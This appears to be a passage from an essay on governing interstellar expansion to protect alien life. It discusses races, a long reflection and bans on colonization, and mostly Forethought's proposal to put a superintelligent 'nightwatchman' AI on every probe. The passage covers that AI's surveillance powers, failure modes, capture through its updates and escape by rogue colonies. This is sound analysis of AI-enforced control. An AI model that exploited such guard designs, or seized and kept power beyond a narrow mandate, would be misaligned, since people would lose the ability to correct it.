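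Assadi gives a historical reason to take early dominance seriously. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration could raise the share of a country that now has 15 per cent to something like 95 per cent.

If one faction wins early, selection between rival factions stops, and so does the fear that makes careful factions cut corners. The fate of alien life then depends on what the winner values, now and later. Suppose three factions in ten would guard living planets, and each of the ten is equally likely to win. There is a 30 per cent chance that the winner protects nearly all the life it can find, and a 70 per cent chance that it makes no effort to protect any. A race in which those three factions had 30 per cent of the probes would save about 30 per cent of inhabited systems, if first claims held. The average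 is about the same, but with an early winner the fate of nearly all that life depends on a single outcome.

The comparison changes if people care about alien life only a little. A company that slightly prefers living oceans to dead ones may abandon that preference in a race, when any delay could lose it a star. If it has already won, it can inspect each system for as long as it likes and skip the living ones while giving up very little. Many people who say they don't want alien life destroyed might care only this much. An early winner would protect alien life better than a race would if it cared a little, but microbes would be no safer if it didn't care at all.

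### Waiting in order to think

Some philosophers want humanity to delay expansion even if nobody is racing. They propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from extinction and works out what is valuable before rearranging the universe to match. Ord has proposed one lasting centuries or more, Wei Dai thousands or millions of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) similarly suggests delaying launches until people have settled the rules that probes should carry.

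The proposals are about human values in general, but a delay could also help microbes in a practical way by giving astronomers time to find them. In the earlier example, a telescope spotted half of the inhabited systems in a galaxy of 100 billion stars and missed about 50 million. If centuries of work on telescopes raised the success rate to 99 per cent, astronomers would miss about a million. Life buried under ice would still be very hard to find, but careful factions could use the time to agree on a blanket rule for planets that might have liquid water.

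The time would also let people argue about what they owe to microbes. That helps only if arguing brings them closer together, and Assadi gives three reasons it might. Some disagreements about values may really be disagreements about facts, there may be moral truths for people to discover, or people's values may simply converge as they think them through. The state and the company don't seem to disagree about any facts, so the first reason hardly applies to them.

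Hanson's (2021) *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* rejects the proposal. A reply on an effective altruism forum, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, argues that the dispute is about values, because the reflection is meant to make the future good by something like present standards and Hanson doesn't particularly want that. If so, Hanson's objection should trouble people who suspect that our descendants will know better, but not those who want present concern for alien life to last.

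*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that if humanity stopped making physical progress, it might get worse at reasoning and lose the ability to make moral progress, which was the point of stopping. Past societies changed many of their moral views while their technology and ways of life were also changing. But a ban on leaving the solar system is much narrower than a ban on physical progress. People could still build, experiment and settle nearby asteroids, and they would probably learn more about microbes by doing so.

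*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about human thinking. It argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize how bad they are, so they need a long process of fixing these flaws before they use extremely powerful technologies. That process might fail. If this argument is right, no date for ending the wait is safe, because the people deciding whether they are ready would have the same flaws.

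### The price of keeping everyone at home

Torres goes further than the advocates of a long reflection. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about Torres's work, the danger of catastrophic war in space makes delaying colonization extremely desirable, and "the longer the delay, the better". A critic of Torres replies that the same reasoning would justify rigid and repressive control of humanity on Earth.

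In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson describes how that control might come about. Human groups have long been growing larger and enforcing more rules, so a strong world government seems likely within a few centuries. If that government managed competition, overpopulation and changes in people's values, independent colonies could undo its work. They could breed as fast as they liked, drift away from everyone else's values and outcompete industries at home, and they would lower the status of those in charge. The government couldn't supervise colonies that take decades to answer a message, and a failure with just one would be enough for expansion to run out of control. Hanson thinks it would be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonization.

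Because a single escape would break the ban, it becomes more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If there is one chance in 10,000 each year that somebody escapes, the ban has about a 63 per cent chance of failing within 10,000 years. To be 99 per cent confident that it will last that long, the government would have to reduce the risk to about one in a million a year. One commenter under Hanson's essay points out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, which has the world's strictest rules against leaving, and asks what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever.

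That comparison makes the ban look a little harder to enforce than it might be. A refugee can walk across a border, while a group escaping to another star needs a working probe and a factory to build it, so the government might have to watch only a few factories instead of everybody. But technology tends to get cheaper. If a few friends could eventually build a 70-gram probe in a garage, the government would have to watch garages too, and the critic of Torres would have a strong case.

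Controlling how people leave might be enough to protect alien life. A government could let any faction go, as long as its probes could not land on planets with life. It would still have to inspect every launch, but fewer people would try to evade inspection, because most who wanted to leave could do so legally. Hanson's government would object to this compromise, since independent colonies would still threaten its other policies.

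### What factions could sign now

The main existing law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars countries from claiming territory in space by use, occupation or any other means. It also requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, which is the closest it comes to protecting alien life. Even near Earth it leaves questions open, such as who owns mined resources, and the United States lets its companies own and sell what they mine. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) argues that the ways we manage and govern interstellar missions will have to develop as those missions become technically possible. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that the space institutions built during the Cold War no longer do what their founders intended.

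80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, by a group that gives career advice, nevertheless suggests that governments might find it easiest to agree on issues that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. MacAskill similarly suggests that the next space law or treaty could include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Few governments would bother to object today. The rules could also take effect at a set threshold, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

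A clause that allowed scientific trips wouldn't by itself protect microbes, since a careless research mission could contaminate their planet. Governments could also easily ignore a promise that required no sacrifice when they made it. But the clause would give careful factions a rule to cite and put the burden of reopening the question on whoever wanted to leave.

MacAskill also wants any major new rules to expire unless governments renew them, because we may not yet know enough to make good ones. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

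A ban on leaving the solar system could backfire if it had an expiry date. If it ended automatically after 20 years, factions might spend those years preparing their launchers and start racing the day it ended. The Antarctic mining ban avoids this because it stays in force until binding rules on mining are ready to replace it.

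## Enforcing rules on colonies light-years apart

Any rule that factions sign before launch also has to hold once their colonists are out of reach. Suppose the state and the company agree to leave living planets alone, but a company colony 50 light-years away starts mining one. People at home see this 50 years later at the earliest. If they immediately send a fleet at half the speed of light, it arrives 150 years after the mining began. On the toy colony's timetable, the rogue colony's probes have already founded more colonies, which launched another wave of probes 30 years before the fleet arrives.

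Orders from home would be little more effective. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. A radio message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and a message to the colony in the example takes 200 times as long as the voyage to Australia.

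Enforcement also requires someone willing to punish the offender. Forethought imagines an aggressor conquering a settled galaxy. Civilizations in neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to hear about it, and would probably rather strengthen their own defences than fight a distant war. A planet with only microbes would have even less protection, because the owners of a stolen system at least want it back, while punishing a colony for killing microbes benefits nobody and would not restore them.

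Forethought accepts that if defence is easier than attack, most colonies could govern themselves in peace. But any one of them could still start a wasteful race, cause enormous suffering, or set off something like vacuum decay. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a mature civilization could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. If each colony had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing any of these things, about 100 colonies would be expected to do so in a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems.

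### A guard on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe carry a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that would enforce a few rules and otherwise leave the colonists alone. Forethought calls it a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does nothing but enforce contracts, protect property and defend its people.

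The idea of a nightwatchman AI comes from a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation but lists the supplement as speculative analysis. The supplement mentions the nightwatchman in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought says other people had similar ideas earlier. For example, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes such an AI the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China on Earth.

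In Forethought's version, the scheme works as follows:

1. Factions delay their launches until they have agreed on the nightwatchman's design and rules, and ideally until technology has almost stopped improving, so that they know what it has to guard against.
2. Every probe leaves with a nightwatchman aboard. In the new colony, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anyone who resists it. This may mean monitoring heavy industry and making sure that any new superintelligent AI either shares its aims or can't interfere.
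3. The nightwatchman lets no probe leave without a copy of itself. It also stops probes that break whatever rules the factions have made against racing.
4. It enforces a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering.
5. It accepts changes to the code from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone.

Colonists could also ask nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between distant systems. Forethought is less sure that nightwatchmen should collect taxes for public goods, which might include defence against aliens. The proposal doesn't mention aliens anywhere else.

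The third step makes the scheme spread. If the first probes carry nightwatchmen, and no nightwatchman lets a probe leave without one, every later colony will have one too. The extra weight should hardly matter, because a self-copying probe needs capable AI anyway for such a complicated job, as Shulman pointed out on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012).

The scheme would also let a careful faction inspect without falling behind its rivals, which it can't do alone, because nightwatchmen would make everyone inspect. In the earlier example, the state and the company would both cross the Milky Way 2,000 years later, and by Ord's figures they would lose almost nothing.

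### What the code would do for alien life

Forethought's code doesn't mention alien life, so how it would treat a living planet is a matter of inference.

The rule on property could make things worse. If the company has a valid claim to an inhabited system, the nightwatchman there would protect the company's mine from anyone who came to rescue the microbes. The number of such claims could be huge. *AI 2040* ends with people receiving shares of the reachable universe, and one commenter puts the average share at about a ten-billionth. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 4.1 billion reachable galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each, would give each person about 41 billion stars. If one system in 1,000 had life, each person would own about 41 million inhabited systems.

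The same rule could protect life if the factions put every inhabited planet in a trust before anyone left. The nightwatchman would then treat mining the planet as theft. But someone would still have to decide which planets belonged to the trust.

The rule against suffering would cover some alien life, but Forethought has in mind suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, so a company that quickly sterilized one ocean full of fish-like animals probably wouldn't break it. Microbes almost certainly can't suffer. A badly worded rule could be dangerous. If it required nightwatchmen to prevent suffering, instead of stopping colonists from creating it, one of them might decide to kill a planet full of hungry, diseased animals to end their suffering.

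### Writing a clause for alien life

A clause that protected alien life would first need to define life. NASA has long used the working definition "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Testing microbes in deep ice against this definition would be hard because they may take centuries to divide. The definition might also exclude a civilization of machines. *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* (Michaud, 2013) opens with Arthur C. Clarke's suggestion that machines may be the real masters of the universe.

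It may be easier to list signs of life and protect anything that shows them until someone finds a non-biological explanation. The rule should also cover any life that spacecraft didn't bring, wherever it originated. Asteroid impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and probably from Earth to Mars. If microbes on Mars descended from life on Earth, a rule protecting only life that originated beyond Earth would let a company wipe them out.

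The clause would also need to require inspections. The nightwatchman should do them, because the company's own AI would be working for people who hoped to find no life. But the nightwatchman would need to know when to stop. Suppose each survey has a 50% chance of missing life that is present, and the code allows building only when the chance of life is below one in a million. A planet that starts with a one in 1,000 chance of life would need ten clean surveys in a row, while an icy moon that starts with a one in ten chance would need 17. This calculation holds only if the surveys could fail for different reasons. If they all use a detector that can't recognize a certain kind of cell, repeating the survey won't help rule out that kind of life.

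Colonists could build on asteroids in the meantime, but the clause would have to limit how they used the star. Leaving a gap in a swarm of collectors, as suggested earlier, might not be enough to protect a living planet. Collectors turn most of the light they use into heat, which they have to radiate away. If a swarm near Mercury's distance used all of the Sun's light, Earth would receive about as much power from the swarm's heat as it now does from sunlight. If a gap also let sunlight through, Earth would receive about twice as much power as it does now. Climate models suggest that Earth would start losing its oceans if sunlight were only about 10 per cent stronger.

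Builders could avoid this by angling their radiators to send heat above and below the plane of the planets, or by beaming the energy away with lasers. So the clause should limit the extra heat a living planet receives as well as the light it loses. It should also stop colonists from taking apart large neighbouring planets, whose gravity helps shape the living planet's orbit.

Colonists will sometimes find life after they have settled. If they must then leave, they have a good reason to avoid looking for life or to destroy what they find. Some American landowners have cut down trees early to keep out a protected woodpecker whose presence would restrict how they could use the land. It would be better to require colonists to stop work near the life and to compensate them for the loss. If nightwatchmen found life in one settled system in 10,000 and gave each owner two lifeless systems, everyone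 else would have to contribute about one system in 5,000. Forethought's optional taxes could fund this.

### Locking in the wrong rules

Forethought's first worry is that the scheme is a lock-in event. If the code is too broad and too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress. If it is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue colonists will get around it or rewrite it. Forethought's answer is that people should settle the final version only after careful reflection. It also thinks the scheme may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent a catastrophe, since the alternatives could mean giving up freedom or diversity altogether.

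A code that left out microbes would be hard to correct later. Forethought doesn't expect such codes to need updating for new ways to destroy the universe, because scientists will probably have worked out the relevant physics before anyone leaves. Rules on biology are more likely to need updating, because people will learn most of what there is to know about alien life by visiting it.

Distant colonies would often have to interpret the rules without help. Olson's calculation, described earlier, gives the share of colonies that can send a message home. A colony that also needs a reply must allow time for a second signal, so d/v + 2d can't exceed R, and the share falls to 1/(1 + 2v)³. At half the speed of light, only colonies in one-eighth of the settled volume could get a reply. In the other seven-eighths, a nightwatchman that finds something strange in an ocean has to decide for itself whether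 the thing is alive.

*AI 2040*'s rules against slavery and torture raise a similar problem. The supplement says a superintelligence might need some thought to define slavery and torture precisely, and one reader asked why an AI that could do that wouldn't go on to solve the rest of moral philosophy. One of the scenario's writers replied that it might be able to, but that making AI that good at philosophy could be very difficult and might not happen by default. If nightwatchmen have to decide what counts as life, they need the same philosophical ability.

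Another reader thought such rules were nowhere near enough. A defender replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas, and that agreeing to tolerate each other had worked better than most deals people tried after wars over religion. But microbes can't bargain as religious rivals did, so someone else would have to insist on a clause protecting them.

### One flaw in every copy

If every nightwatchman has the same bug, every colony has it too. Forethought suggests building different designs to enforce the same rules, but each additional design raises the chance that at least one is flawed.

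If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere carries a 1 per cent chance that every nightwatchman fails. Using ten carries nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one design fails, though the failure would probably affect only a tenth of the colonies. If one rogue colony can destroy the universe, a single design is much safer. For living planets, the average loss is 1 per cent in both cases, but ten designs make it much less likely that every planet dies. So nightwatchmen could share one design for controlling launches and use several different life detectors.

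Forethought wants nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, is far below one. Keeping that number to 0.01 across the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate would require a failure rate of about one in 41 billion trillion per star system. A clause on alien life could work with far less reliable nightwatchmen. If one in 1,000 failed to protect its planet, 99.9 per cent of living planets would still be safe, as long as the failures didn't let unguarded probes escape.

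### Watching the colonists

Nightwatchmen would have to watch people closely enough to stop them from building superweapons or launching unguarded probes. Forethought thinks this might mean monitoring every large industrial site, and accepts that some people would find the future less worthwhile as a result. But it says nightwatchmen could check loosely for breaches of minor rules and otherwise let colonists run their own affairs. Protecting a living planet should take relatively little surveillance, since a nightwatchman could put sensors around the planet rather than in every factory.

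Forethought also suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable system is settled and galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. If one galaxy then destroyed itself, the damage couldn't spread. Forethought notes that this wouldn't prevent astronomical suffering. It wouldn't protect alien life either, because the miners who threaten a living planet are already in its system, and cutting that system off would only make rescue impossible. Nightwatchmen would need to keep enforcing any clause on alien life for as long as that life existed.

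Forethought would probably oppose its own nightwatchman scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce the narrow code and do nothing else. It wouldn't trust any present government with this kind of power, but it thinks people will probably be able to build provably secure AI for the job eventually.

An AI nightwatchman has to follow the code even when powerful people want something else. If it were only intent-aligned, doing whatever its operators wanted, anyone who gained control of its updates could delete the clause on alien life from the code in every colony within reach.

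This clause may also be harder to guarantee than the rest of the code. Engineers can prove that software meets a precise specification, and "no probe leaves without a copy" is fairly precise, but nobody has a precise specification of life. The earlier idea of leaving alone every world that might have liquid water would be much easier to verify, though it would protect many lifeless oceans and miss any life that doesn't need water.

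### Outside the scheme

The scheme depends on covering the first launch. Forethought warns against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a guard that arrived late. Factions that expect a treaty also have a reason to leave before it takes effect.

One escape would do more damage if the rules slowed everyone else down. Suppose the code limits colonies to hops of 40 light-years to reduce waste. In the toy model, they cross the Milky Way in 250,000 years, while a rogue lineage making 50-light-year hops crosses it in 240,000. That gives the rogue lineage 10,000 years to take the best systems on the far side, including any with life. The code could let the other colonies speed up once they learned of the escape, but the news would take decades or centuries to reach them.

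Forethought would probably allow an exception for very slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves. They don't threaten to start a race, so they may not need a nightwatchman. But a slow research probe with a few bacteria on its landing legs could contaminate an alien ocean, so a clause on alien life would have to require every probe to be sterile, including these.

Assadi passes on the researcher Lukas Finnveden's point that even if humans stop competing among themselves, they may meet aliens who never agreed to the scheme. Nearly all the published work on contact had assumed that aliens would come to us, as Michaud points out, but sending our own machines to other stars begins to reverse the roles. A civilization with radio that has never left its planet might find that a human holds the title to its asteroids and a superintelligent guard enforces it. To prevent this, the code would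 have to recognize aliens as owners of their own system, and perhaps of some room to expand.

Aliens who had already begun to expand would be harder to deal with, because if they were careless, they might take every system that restrained humans left for later. But a modest speed limit would lose humans little territory. If two civilizations start at the same time and expand toward each other, one at 0.400 of light speed and the other at 0.417, the slower one still gets 49 per cent of the distance between them. At half the other's speed, it would get a third. Nightwatchmen could also make human promises more believable, since aliens who could inspect one would know what every human colony was bound to do.

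Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that we are probably not alone and that there may already be a "cosmic host" whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, beings who are simulating us, or gods. Bostrom suggests humility may be the appropriate attitude. If such a host cares how newcomers treat weaker life, sparing microbes would be prudent as well as kind. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AI would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike.
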